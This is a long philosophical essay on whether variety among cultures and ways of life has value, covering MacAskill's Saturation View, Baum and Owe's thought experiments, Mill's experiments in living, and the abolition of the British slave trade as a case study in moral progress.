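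The argument from choice also gives little reason to keep whole societies different. Heyd cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who defended diversity because people need worthwhile options to run their own lives, but Heyd notes that they can often find those options within one culture. Most people will never seriously consider joining a distant culture. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh gives a better reason to want distant cultures to exist. No culture can express every human value, and seeing how others live shows people what their own way of life leaves out, even if they would never give it up.

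If people in all hundred cultures of World B gradually and freely adopted a single way of life, and could still start another whenever they liked, Habermas and Appiah would have little objection. Parekh would regret losing the chance to see his own society from the outside. Anyone else who regrets the outcome must value variety for some reason other than people's freedom to create it.

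## The case for realising as many kinds of good life as possible

Some philosophers think a world is better, other things being equal, when its inhabitants collectively live more kinds of good life. On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether those kinds are old or new, or whether founders, planners or accidents produced them.

Thomas Aquinas observed that an angel is better than a stone, but that two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. Plato and Leibniz suggested, in different ways, that a perfectly good God would create many forms of worthwhile life, not only the best one. These claims concern intrinsic value, the value something has apart from its effects. Parekh's reason for wanting distant cultures to exist, by contrast, does not apply if they are so distant that nobody can learn of them.

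In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He asks whether they would hope for a lifeless rock or a living planet, and for microbes alone or reefs and rainforests. He then asks whether some of its creatures should have language, art and jokes, and whether those creatures should all share the same opinions or disagree, even about ethics. Schwitzgebel hopes for the richer option every time, but admits that he has only stated this view vividly, not argued for it. In most of these comparisons, the richer option also adds life, intelligence and probably happiness, so only the last one tests the value of variety alone.

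A commenter on Schwitzgebel's essay considers a dilemma in which some people would pull a lever to save lives and others would refuse. If one choice is right, anyone who hopes for a mixture is hoping that some people act wrongly. The essay contains a partial answer, which is that many moral dilemmas have no single best solution, and that the values of a farmer, an athlete and a civil rights lawyer are too closely tied to how they live to be made uniform. This supports variety within the bounds of reasonable disagreement, but someone has to decide what counts as reasonable.

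### Three cups, or a cup, a ball and a shoe

Baum and Owe devised three thought experiments to find out whether variety of any sort has intrinsic value. In the first, the universe is about to vanish, and humanity can save one space capsule whose contents nobody will ever see. If only household objects are available, Baum and Owe would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. They worry that this preference might depend on seeing the objects as humanity's last relics, so they substitute a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, imaginary objects about which we know only that they differ. They would still want one of each, even if a random process did the choosing. They extend the preference to people, provided that everyone aboard would live equally well whoever else was there. Readers who don't share these intuitions will find little in the thought experiment to change their minds.

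The second thought experiment is a box that maximises the variety of whatever anyone puts inside it and changes nothing else. They feel torn, because if variety is good, more of it should be better, but too much can seem a mess, as it would in a painting. They lean towards more variety. They suspect their unease comes from the difficulty of imagining anything so complex, and from the fact that excessive variety stops real ecosystems and societies from working.

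If all of humanity went into the box, everyone might end up with one shared language and a second language that nobody else speaks. That would create billions of languages but hardly billions of cultures, because nobody could converse in the new ones. Baum and Owe accept that the definition of variety matters a great deal at this scale. They would give up some types for a more interesting overall pattern. With room for 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types, with several copies of some, over 100 different objects.

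In the third, a genie offers to rearrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best. If only wellbeing matters, that might be one small, very happy pattern repeated everywhere. One of the two philosophers would accept this, and would use variety only to choose between arrangements that are equally good in other ways. The other would give up some wellbeing for variety, but not much. They agree that variety should count for little when other intrinsic values are at stake, though they list this among their less certain findings. Their disagreement matters for cultures because, if variety only breaks ties, keeping more than one way of life could not justify giving up even a little happiness, whereas if variety has a small weight of its own, it could when enough ways of life would otherwise be lost.

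### Why standard theories favour copies

MacAskill gives variety a much larger role. He and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have been developing a population axiology, a theory of which possible populations are better than others. His first draft of the theory, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), starts from what he calls the monoculture problem. If digital minds become possible, a future civilisation could find the life that produces the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources and copy it without limit. Almost every existing theory implies that this would be the best thing to do.

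MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply that it is worse.

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in the first and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
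- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Variety contains three people with wellbeing of 8, 9 and 10. If we raise the first two to 10 but leave all three lives as different as they were, the improved world is better than Variety by Pareto. Homogeneity also has three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is as good as the improved world. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety. The proof depends only on wellbeing levels, so the result is the same whether the three people are a nun, a surgeon and a sailor or three identical surgeons.

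MacAskill responds by restricting both principles to comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same. The first step of the proof remains valid, because the three people keep their different lives, but the second does not. Restricting the principles is a drawback, since both are attractive, but he gives several reasons for accepting it. Someone who could live for an extraordinarily long time would probably not choose to repeat her single best moment for ever, even if she were guaranteed never to get bored. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than any replica of it, and each further replica seems to add less. He would also regard it as a tremendous loss if some wonderful experience never happened because a marginally better one always took its place.

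Chappell (2011) had already proposed in *Value Holism* that lives count for less the more alike they are, and MacAskill adds a formula. Chappell left open which differences matter, though he suggested that a difference in lifestyle or fundamental goals matters more than one in hair colour.

He imagines all possible types of experience on a map, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds light to its own place on the map, and a little to neighbouring places, in proportion to how good it is. Each place has a maximum brightness, and the first good experiences of a type brighten it quickly while later ones add less and less. The value of a world is the total brightness of this map minus that of a matching map for bad experiences.

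A toy version in the Forethought draft has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The type in the middle covers experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and these affect only their own square. The other eight cover better and worse ones, which also spread to every adjacent square, including diagonally. If x is the amount of good experience that reaches a square, its brightness is

φ(x) = x / (x + 1).

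So one unit gives a brightness of 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives more than 1. A world with only one type can light at most six squares (its own and five neighbours), so its value stays below 6 however many happy copies it contains, while a varied world's value can approach 9.

### Three histories with the same total welfare

An invented case, simpler than MacAskill's, shows what this implies for keeping old ways of life and making new ones. In it, there is no spread between types, all the experiences are good, and history has three periods, which we count together.

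| History | Types ever lived | Welfare per type | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types, kept throughout | 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 3 × φ(9) = 2.7 |
| Three new types in each period | 9 | 3 | 9 × φ(3) = 6.75 |
| Nine types, kept throughout | 9 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 9 × φ(3) = 6.75 |

Total welfare is 27 in every row, so a theory that only adds up welfare would rank the histories equally. On the Saturation View, the history that repeats three types is much the worst. The other two tie because they cover the range of types equally well, even though people in one kept inventing new ways to live and people in the other had a complete collection from the start and never changed it. The collection has to consist of living people, however. A recording of a harvest festival adds value only when someone enjoys watching it, and the value it adds is that of the experience of watching a recording.

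The tie depends on counting the periods together. If we instead valued each period separately and added the results, the first two histories would tie at 3 × 3 × φ(3) = 6.75, and the nine permanent types would score 3 × 9 × φ(1) = 13.5. Only variety at a given moment would then matter, so replacing old types with new ones would gain nothing. MacAskill, however, counts the past. He thinks that if perfect replicas of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would be natural to prefer creating something new to creating another replica.

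Counted that way, World B would be better than the unchanging World A, provided that its new cultures really differ from the ones that ended. But the types being counted are kinds of experience or life, not cultures. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, partly because applying the theory to whole lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. A culture then matters for the experiences it makes possible. Two peoples with different languages and gods may enjoy friendship, music and food in much the same way, in which case losing one of them would remove few kinds of good experience.

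The toy curve also levels off much sooner than the one he prefers, on which value rises almost in proportion to welfare until the number of near-identical experiences is enormous. Suppose each type needed 1,000 units to reach half its maximum brightness, so that φ(x) = x / (x + 1,000). The two histories with nine types would then be only about 0.6 per cent better than the one with three. For populations like today's, the Saturation View therefore ranks outcomes almost the same way as adding up welfare does, and would seldom favour preserving a community or creating a new one if that made people noticeably less happy.

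Variety could matter much more for a civilisation that spreads across galaxies. In his replies to critics, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives descended from human ones and covered a minority of the possible kinds of life. He says such a future might leave out AI and alien-like forms of life. Preserving every present culture would keep only a few kinds of life, and most of the remaining value would lie in forms that nobody has tried. This favours exploration, but only as a way to find new kinds of good life.

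Individuals may not do this exploring on their own. MacAskill imagines future beings who each choose the best life they can find and all end up with the same one. If they value variety, they might prefer an agreement that different groups will live differently, much as minority-language speakers might all prefer a language law to the result of their separate choices. Such an agreement could be voluntary, but a planner could produce the same range of lives by assigning people to them. The Saturation View would rank the two outcomes equally if people were equally happy in both, though Habermas would not. MacAskill can reply that the theory concerns which outcomes are better, and that it may still be wrong to bring about a good outcome by force.

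### Better for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Thornley points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's life better. The greater variety of the universe is little comfort to that person. Thornley cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

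MacAskill accepts that greater variety might benefit nobody, because his claim is about the pattern of value across the world. He adds that if a change can be good only by benefiting someone, then art, knowledge and the natural environment also have no value beyond what people get from them. He also returns to the choice within a single life, in which a woman chooses many wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating her best one. Some of her moments are slightly worse as a result, but that is no reason to object to her choice, because her life as a whole is richer. He suggests that perhaps we should think of all beings as sharing one life.

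Most people will find the last step the hardest to accept. The woman lives through all her moments and can remember and compare them, but nobody lives through everyone's life. A LessWrong commenter on *The Saturation View* tests the comparison by removing memory. Given a choice between an amazing experience and a slightly lesser one, with no memory of having had either, the commenter would choose the amazing one every time. If others would too, people may dislike repetition because they know they are repeating themselves, and the copies in Homogeneity need not know that.

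Another way to put the objection is that the universe has no point of view, so its pattern cannot be dull for anyone. Chappell replies that total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, cannot consistently argue this way. They think it would be worse if a billion happy people never came into existence, even though those people would not be there to complain. Anyone who thinks this accepts that we can have a reason to do something without owing it to any particular individual. The reply works against total utilitarians, but not against people who think morality consists only of what we owe to one another.

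Because of the non-identity problem, people harmed by variety would also be rarer than Thornley's example suggests. A woman with a wellbeing of 8 in a varied distant future would usually not have existed in a uniform one, so variety has not made her worse off. This weakens the objection that variety harms someone, but it does not explain why variety is good.

Other critics think the appeal of Variety comes from wellbeing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *The Saturation View* argues that people imagine being bored in a uniform world and then count that boredom as a loss of variety, even though everyone's wellbeing in the example already accounts for it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that exact copies could live so well, because they would either be deceived about having friends and families unlike themselves or know only people identical to themselves.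 If either makes their lives worse, ordinary theories can already explain why Homogeneity is bad.

This explanation would still allow a civilisation to copy an entire varied world. A million planets could each have the same hundred cultures and the same people, who would have real friends and strangers to meet. One commenter on MacAskill's replies finds this far less troubling than a universe of identical individuals. On the Saturation View, however, each additional copy would eventually add less value. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the millionth planet probably wants people to have variety in their own lives and does not mind how much variety the universe contains.

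### A twin, a stranger and a torturer

A reader of Forethought's newsletter who has an identical twin with a very similar life asks whether he has less moral worth than other people. Answering a related question, MacAskill says that a single copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the original, and that the discount matters only when there are vast numbers of near-duplicates. But the theory implies that a person's joy could be worth almost nothing because of what strangers felt long ago or in another galaxy. MacAskill replies that distant beings would make a difference only if their experiences were very similar to ours. If the universe is infinite, though, every possible experience may already have occurred infinitely many times, and then nothing anyone does could add value. MacAskill's preferred solution is to let such acts add an infinitely small amount of value, which would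 at least make a good deed better than a bad one.

Suffering raises a more serious problem. If a thousand people must suffer, is it worse for each to suffer in a different way? Baum and Owe struggle with a version of this question with three people in the space capsule, and tentatively think that one type of pain would be better than three. MacAskill has a weak intuition in the same direction. But if bad experiences work in the same way as good ones, each additional case of a familiar kind of suffering adds less to how bad the world is. In the toy formula, the first unit of some type of suffering makes the world worse by 0.5. The tenth makes it worse by φ(10) − φ(9), or about 0.009, which is 55 times less, even though the tenth victim suffers as much as the first.

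Chappell noticed in 2011 that his own principle might make factory farming less bad than it seems, if most of the hens have nearly identical experiences, and he called this "somewhat disconcerting". The same reasoning applies to bad customs. If many societies impose a similar misery on their servants, the suffering of servants in any one of them would count for less.

MacAskill considers adding up suffering without limit, so that every victim counts fully. But because the good in a world would still have an upper limit, a tiny chance of vast enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. He could also treat all suffering as a single type, so that varied tortures would be no worse than uniform ones. But as long as the badness of suffering has a maximum, later victims count for less. He thinks any theory that prevents tiny probabilities from dominating decisions will have some implication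 like this, and he regards the problem as the strongest argument against his view.

### Who draws the map?

Anyone who uses the theory has to decide which experiences are similar and how much each region of the map can contribute. Stirling's measure of variety raises the same problem on a much smaller scale, because it needs a table of distances between types. MacAskill is willing to choose the distances, which he does not claim to have discovered, so that the theory fits considered moral judgements, including judgements about which variety is worth having.

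One of those choices concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. The Saturation View avoids this conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the assumption an ad hoc patch, since there might be more ways for life to be mediocre than excellent. MacAskill partly defends it by suggesting that some regions may be open only to very good experiences. A bicycle ride can be only just worth having, but he doubts that a creative insight or an encounter with the sublime can be. That is plausible for those examples, but they give little indication of how large the regions are.

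Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) makes a more basic objection. The institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, agrees that varied lives are better than copies but thinks MacAskill has misunderstood why. Following Mill, it holds that people find out which lives are good by living them, and it regards variety as the condition under which value arises, not as an end in itself. A theorist who sets out the range of good lives in advance must already know what future people will discover and come to care about. Drawing on Karl Popper, the institute argues that nobody can know this, because predicting future knowledge would require already having it.

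MacAskill need not claim such knowledge. Someone can believe that an unexplored continent contains valuable things without being able to list them, and her ignorance gives her a reason to explore. The Saturation View can therefore support experiments, free debate and new communities as ways of finding good kinds of life. The objection is more damaging if someone uses the map to plan a society, because the planner would be using the intuitions of people alive now to score ways of life that nobody has lived.

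The dispute also affects the two histories that tied at 6.75. In one, people had nine types from the start, while in the other they discovered six new ones along the way. For MacAskill, the search matters only for the experiences people have during it and because of it. If Cosmos Institute is right, a complete collection could not have existed at the start, because nobody would yet have known what belonged in it.

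## The case that new ways of life teach people what is good

Cosmos Institute took its objection from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people often can't tell whether a way of life is good until somebody has lived it. In *On Liberty*, his 1859 defence of individual freedom, Mill asks for "different experiments of living" and wants people to test the worth of new ways of life in practice. Philosophers now usually use the phrase "experiment in living" to mean trying out a way of life that the person living it and others can learn from. On this view, new cultures are valuable for what they teach, and the argument for them has three steps.

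1. The values that people hold now contain errors.
2. Some of those errors come to light only when somebody lives differently.
3. So a world in which nobody tries new ways of life will keep those errors.

In World A, the same hundred cultures last for ten centuries. People in each culture could still learn from the other ninety-nine, but they would never discover anything that none of the hundred already practised.

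The first premise is hard to reject without claiming that one's own society is the first to have got everything right. The second needs more defence. One reason to believe it is that a prohibition can prevent people from getting the evidence that would show it is mistaken. Victorian doctors warned that university study would damage women's health, and the women who went anyway showed that it didn't. In *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell use "de-moralization" to mean progress in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong. Conservatives reply that dropping old norms is arrogant and will have unforeseen bad effects. Buchanan and Powell think this is too simple, because the evolved capacities that entrench bad norms can also help people escape them. In any case, the conservative warning is a reason to let a few people try a change before everyone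 adopts it.

The three steps show that some errors will last if nobody experiments, but not that experiments will remove them. That also requires people to recognise better ways of living when they see them, and to copy them more often than they copy worse ones.

MacAskill calls for free speech and migration in a "morally exploratory" world, but these will improve values only if better ideas spread and people move to better societies. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Patel, he calls good moral argument "a weak force" and contrasts it with economic growth. If only one society in thousands is growing, it will eventually make up almost the whole world economy. Useful inventions therefore tend to win in the long run, but no similar process ensures that kind societies outgrow cruel ones.

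### Testing a theory by living it

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats experiments in living as tests of ideas about what is good. Her main case in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) is Mill's own life. Mill's father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty Mill fell into a depression, and he later credited Wordsworth's poetry with helping him out of it. Anderson reads the crisis as evidence against Bentham's theory and the recovery as evidence for another, in which the enjoyment of beauty or nobility ranks above other pleasures.

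This is an odd experiment because Mill was both its subject and its judge. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal it is. Mill might have recovered without Wordsworth, and poetry might not have helped another depressed Benthamite.

Outsiders can at least watch a communal experiment. Robert Owen, a Welsh-born factory owner, founded the community of New Harmony in Indiana in 1825, hoping that common property and good schooling would make people better. It broke up within about three years. Observers could blame common property, the mixture of settlers or Owen's long absences, but they could not tell from one failed community which explanation was right.

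Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni consider smaller trials in *Moral Experiments* (2023). They imagine a woman who usually lies when a friend asks about an unflattering dress, but this time tells the truth. The friend reacts exactly as expected, but the woman doesn't feel she has done anything wrong, so she changes her mind about when to lie. She has learned something about morality without learning any new fact about her friend. Popper and Hänni distinguish this from an experiment in living, which mostly tests what makes people happy, though they admit the line is blurred.

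Popper and Hänni argue that it isn't enough to imagine telling the truth, because anyone can abandon a thought experiment when it becomes uncomfortable, and because people build imaginary cases out of the moral concepts they already have. They also cite a study in which participants who believed they could really shock one mouse to spare five were more likely to do it than people who only imagined the choice. The result shows that imagined and real choices differ, but not which group judged better.

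### A trial that pays everyone except its founders

People may try fewer new ways of life than would be good for everyone. Suppose that a new kind of community costs its founders 5, in money, work and discomfort. It has a 10 per cent chance of finding something worth 1 to each of a hundred communities, including their own. On average, the founders get back

0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

while all hundred communities together get

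0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10.

The trial returns twice what it costs, but the founders expect to lose 4.9, so on these figures they won't start.

Economists call a good with this problem a public good. One person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and nobody can easily keep others from using it. Popper and Hänni argue that moral experiments are public goods, since anyone can learn from a neighbour's mistake without paying for it, and conclude that society should subsidise them. In the example, if the other ninety-nine communities each paid 0.05, the founders would receive 4.95 on top of their expected 0.1, just enough to cover the cost, and every contributor would still expect to gain 0.05.

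The case for a subsidy depends on how many communities can use the finding. If fewer than fifty can, the trial costs more than it returns. Mill gives a reason to worry that few can. He compares ways of life to coats and boots, which have to fit the person, and he wants variety partly because people differ and need different lives. The more they differ, the less one community's discovery will help another.

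Founders seldom make this calculation. A prophet or revolutionary who is certain that the new life is worth 6 to each follower will gladly give up 5 for it. Overconfidence probably produces many of the experiments that a cautious person would leave to others.

Findings are also worth more the earlier they come. Popper and Hänni imagine someone who doesn't know whether eating animals is wrong and tosses a coin each day to decide whether to eat meat. A class in butchery would settle the question. If the right choice is worth 100 more than the wrong one, knowing the answer gains 50 a day on average, because the coin already gives the right choice half the time. (The draft's figure of 100 doesn't account for this.) The class is worth up to 500,000 to someone with 10,000 days left, and up to 50,000 to someone with 1,000.

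A civilisation with a long future therefore has a strong reason to experiment now, but a weaker one later if it runs out of things to learn. Mill defends diversity only while people remain poor at seeing every side of a question, and some people think that learning may one day be complete. But if circumstances keep changing, old findings will go out of date and people will still need new ones.

What people learn also depends on who does the experimenting. Popper and Hänni accept that ten trials with the same flaw tell people much less than ten independent ones, so a hundred communities of like-minded people may all miss the same thing. This favours communities that differ a great deal. But the political philosopher Gerald Gaus pointed out that people with very different perspectives, though they search more widely, find it harder to agree that what one of them has found is an improvement.

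### What ended the British slave trade?

In 1783 an English court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose sailors had thrown 133 enslaved Africans into the sea. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, compared the case to throwing horses overboard. In the same year the House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the slave trade. Within a decade it voted overwhelmingly to abolish the trade, although the trade remained legal until 1807. The historian Philip Morgan calls the abolition of the trade "an improbable event" (Morgan 2010). Britain did not free the people already enslaved in its colonies until decades later.

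The Quakers are the best candidate among the abolitionists for a community whose experiment taught a nation something. They had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, Brown says they were able to stop because they had no fixed theology and made more room for dissenters than other churches did. They were also uneasy about wealth and hostile to violence, and slavery involved a great deal of both. Members who thought slaveholding un-Quaker could therefore win over the rest. At first they wanted only to be better Quakers, but the politics of the American Revolution led them to take the cause to outsiders.

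Anderson thinks that social movements support their moral claims by creating new ways of living. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture of hers that begins with John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious but captained slave ships without scruples, and looked back on this in horror only after abolitionists had seriously challenged the trade. Anderson argues that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until a movement contests their claims and sets up institutions based on other norms. She does not think such movements always succeed or are always progressive.

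The Quakers showed that a prosperous community could give up owning slaves. But in Brown's account, the community matters mainly as a place where dissent could survive and grow into a campaign. He doesn't describe Parliament as learning from Quaker households. He also thinks it took no great insight to see that slavery was wrong. Many people were horrified when they heard about the slave trade and then did nothing, much as people today know where their meat comes from and eat it anyway.

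If Brown is right, abolition is a poor example of an error that only a new way of life could reveal. The British may instead have needed to learn that their empire could manage without slavery, and nobody could be sure of that until somebody tried it.

Argument alone had limited effects. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet demanded immediate equal rights for women, but proposed that most slaves wait decades for their freedom. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson sees racial bias in this difference. She thinks powerful people seldom correct such a bias until people with less power disrupt the lives of the powerful.

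Enslaved people resisted, but historians don't think the threat of uprisings did much to end the slave trade in 1807. Animal Charity Evaluators, which has studied abolition for lessons about campaigning, reports that opponents of abolition invoked that threat far more often than supporters did. Resistance mattered more to emancipation than to ending the trade. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue freed themselves and founded Haiti, and a failed rising in Demerara eventually made British opinion more favourable to freeing slaves. According to Brown, none of the white abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted.

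Some writers have thought that economic interests would have ended slavery anyway. Marx saw it as a stage that advanced economies would outgrow. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against the slave system once industrial capitalism no longer needed it. Brown replies that the antislavery movement arose when the slave trade was at its height, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He thinks interests mattered instead because Britain and its American colonies, when they quarrelled, each found it useful to blame the other for slavery, which made a political issue of a subject almost everyone had avoided. British diplomatic and military pressure then pushed other countries to follow.

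The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adds that a lasting campaign against slavery began only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent campaigns. This is reasonable evidence about the centuries before 1780, but weaker evidence about those that followed, because once Britain was pressing other countries to stop, nobody could find out which would have stopped by themselves.

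If Williams is right, the Quakers made little difference. If Brown is right, variety doesn't reliably bring progress, since Europe had been full of different sects and nations for centuries without producing such a movement. But an unusual community can then matter a great deal, and a world with more of them has more chances. Suppose that any one community has a 1 per cent chance of starting a movement like this in a given century. A hundred independent communities then have a

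1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

chance that at least one will. A hundred communities that think exactly alike have barely more than the original 1 per cent.

The people who start such movements may not be very exploratory themselves. MacAskill's main example of a moral pioneer is the Quaker Benjamin Lay. Schliesser observes that Lay appealed to conscience, a word Schliesser doesn't think MacAskill's book uses. Lay did not regard slavery as an open question. If everybody held their values tentatively, there might be fewer people like him.

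### The plantation was new too

The settlement of the Americas also increased the variety of human societies. Brown says that the settlers knew they were building societies different from Europe's. One new kind was the colony that lived by exporting sugar or tobacco grown by enslaved Africans. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* says that European traders shipped about twelve million people across the Atlantic. Between 10 and 15 per cent died on the voyage, and at least as large a share died within a year of landing. The survivors and their children faced permanent enslavement.

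Slavery was ancient, but the form and scale of plantation slavery were new. Planters experimented and made money, and others copied them. Good ideas are supposed to spread in much the same way. The plantation spread because it benefited the people able to copy it, and its victims had no say in whether it counted as a success.

This is a problem for Mill's history as well as for his theory. He thought Europe owed its progress to the "plurality of paths" that its nations and classes had taken, and that China had stood still for thousands of years because its people were all alike. He was wrong about China, which had changed its dynasties, religions and technology many times. And some of the European nations he praised for their variety, including Britain and France, ran slave trades, so the same variety preceded both plantation slavery and its abolition.

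### Who bears the risk

Mill would reply that the plantation was not the kind of experiment he wanted, because he allows people to act on their opinions only at their own risk and gives them free scope only "short of injury to others". These conditions rule out plantations, but also many other experiments that people might want to learn from. Parents who join a commune expose their children to the risk too, and people can't learn how to treat servants or strangers by experimenting only on themselves.

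A test of whether an action is wrong teaches little unless someone takes a real chance of doing wrong. Popper and Hänni accept this risk more willingly than Mill does, and they think it is often worth taking. They would punish moral pioneers more lightly and wait longer before passing laws on new fields such as gene editing and artificial intelligence, but they would not accept a greater risk of human extinction to gain moral information.

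Giving pioneers lighter sentences is a bad way to subsidise learning. In the earlier example, ninety-nine communities shared the cost of something from which they all expected to gain. A lighter sentence instead places the burden on the victim, who may never benefit. It would be fairer to spend public money on experiments that people join willingly and can leave. Popper and Hänni also suggest, more mildly, that people take on unfamiliar responsibilities, such as running a club, and learn from the decisions these bring.

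People who take part in a social experiment can improve it as well as consent to it. When slavery ended in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, each society had to try out some system of free labour. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people contested the terms and won more freedom than they would have had under the abstract principles of many white abolitionists. Planners designing the new system without them would have learned less about what freedom required.

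People watching these experiments also need to be free to judge them. Swan (2007) points out in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* that Mill would let people feel distaste or even contempt for someone's private choices, so long as they don't interfere. If politeness kept everyone from saying that New Harmony had failed, the next founder would have to discover that again.

### Better by whose standard?

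A planter in 1750 would not have agreed that the plantation was a step backwards, and anyone who cites abolition as progress seems to assume the values that abolition helped to establish. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this circular reasoning by judging how a society changed its moral views. If it did so by reducing bias or by trying new arrangements, its members have some reason to trust the result. She compares this to a medical trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, which makes the answer more credible but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

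Slavery's defenders do badly by this test. Enslaved people kept escaping north, and few if any free workers went south asking to be enslaved, though the defenders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the northern United States. This counted against them even by their own standard, since they had appealed to the slaves' happiness.

Anderson's method is still not neutral. She counts an enslaved person's refusal as evidence because she holds that moral principles must be ones everybody could accept. Someone who thought God had appointed some people to rule others would see the refusal only as disobedience. Philip Kitcher, like the American philosopher John Dewey before him, understands moral progress as solving problems, which doesn't require a known end point, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a problem. Fuerstein, in *Moral Progress as Liberal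 Hegemony*, argues that Dewey's account depends on openly accepting liberal principles, and suspects that the idea of progress itself may depend on this too.

This makes the argument less persuasive to some of the people it concerns. A devout community that rejects liberal standards may see a new way of life as a temptation, not as evidence about what is good, as Anderson does. It can still learn from outsiders when they share an aim, such as raising healthy children, but it has no reason to treat its faith as something for others to test.

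### Looking it up instead

Mill's reasons for not relying on "recorded experience" suggest that new experiments would still teach people something even if they could read about every commune and sect in history and choose the best. He thinks such experience deserves respect and that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before. But the people who left the records may have seen too little or misunderstood what they saw. They may also have been right about themselves, while someone else needs a different life. And a person who follows custom merely because it is custom gets no practice in judging.

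The slaveholders' volumes are an example of the first problem, because a later reader who had only those would think slaves had been content. Records also can't cover what nobody has tried. A member of Parliament in 1787 could read about slave societies going back thousands of years, but could not look up what would happen if an Atlantic empire gave up slavery.

Popper and Hänni concede that a clear enough thinker might sometimes reach the right answer from old evidence. They compare this to physics, where someone could perhaps have worked out special relativity before the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to find the expected variation in the speed of light, though it was much easier afterwards. They also consider replacing real trials with perfect computer simulations, but a simulation good enough to teach moral lessons might contain conscious beings, in which case running it would be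 another experiment on someone.

However, records can reduce the cost of new trials. If reading about New Harmony let the founders in the earlier example cut their costs from 5 to 2.5, the trial would be worthwhile with only twenty-five communities to learn from it. Preserved communities also have some value, since visitors can ask their members questions and see what a written account leaves out. The argument from learning therefore supports keeping both records and preserved communities, but it gives no reason to stop a preserved community from changing when its members want to.

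### How one could test the claim

A single history like Britain's can't show that variety causes moral progress, because tolerance or wealth might produce both new sects and better laws. Researchers would need to compare many societies whose variety differed for some accidental reason, such as where a treaty happened to place a border. They would have to decide in advance which moral errors to look for, then record when each society corrected them. They would also have to count new cruelties, such as plantation slavery, or the results would leave out the harm that new ways of life can do.

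If variety helps because people learn from each other's experiments, more varied societies should correct their errors sooner. This advantage should be smaller where people couldn't see or copy what their neighbours were doing, and if it isn't, something other than learning must explain it. It would count against the whole argument if varied societies took up new cruelties as fast as they dropped old ones.

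Researchers could run a smaller test now. Experiments on group structure and innovation mostly measure technical success, and Popper and Hänni know of none on moral learning. They ask whether people who have faced a real dilemma handle the next one differently from people who only imagined the first. A researcher could randomly assign volunteers to the two groups. A difference would show that experience changes moral judgement, but the researcher would still need a standard that both groups accept before calling the change an improvement.

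## The case for steering or ending cultural change

The argument from learning assumes that people will recognise better ways of living and copy them more often than worse ones. If they do, they may one day know what is good, and would then have little use for new values. Others reject this assumption. They think the values that win out are just those that spread most easily, and that humanity will lose much of what it cares about unless somebody steers cultural change.

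### When the search is over

If some values are correct, and people find out which, any further variety in values consists of mistakes. Nobody now thinks medicine would be better off if a few hospitals still blamed malaria on bad air, as doctors once did. This convergence is an argument against a world that keeps producing people who disagree about what is ultimately worth having, but it is compatible with variety in ways of life. The correct values might call for a great deal of that variety, as MacAskill's Saturation View does, and people who agree about ethics can still speak different languages and cook different food.

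Mistaken values could make the future far worse than it might have been. MacAskill thinks that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best possible one. Suppose that a hundred value systems each control 1 per cent of the universe's resources, that one of them is correct, and that the other ninety-nine produce almost nothing of value by the correct system's standard. The future then achieves about 1 per cent of what it could have. If people created another hundred mistaken value systems and every share halved, it would achieve about half of 1 per cent. Anyone who expects humanity to discover the correct values therefore has a strong reason to want people to stop creating new value systems.

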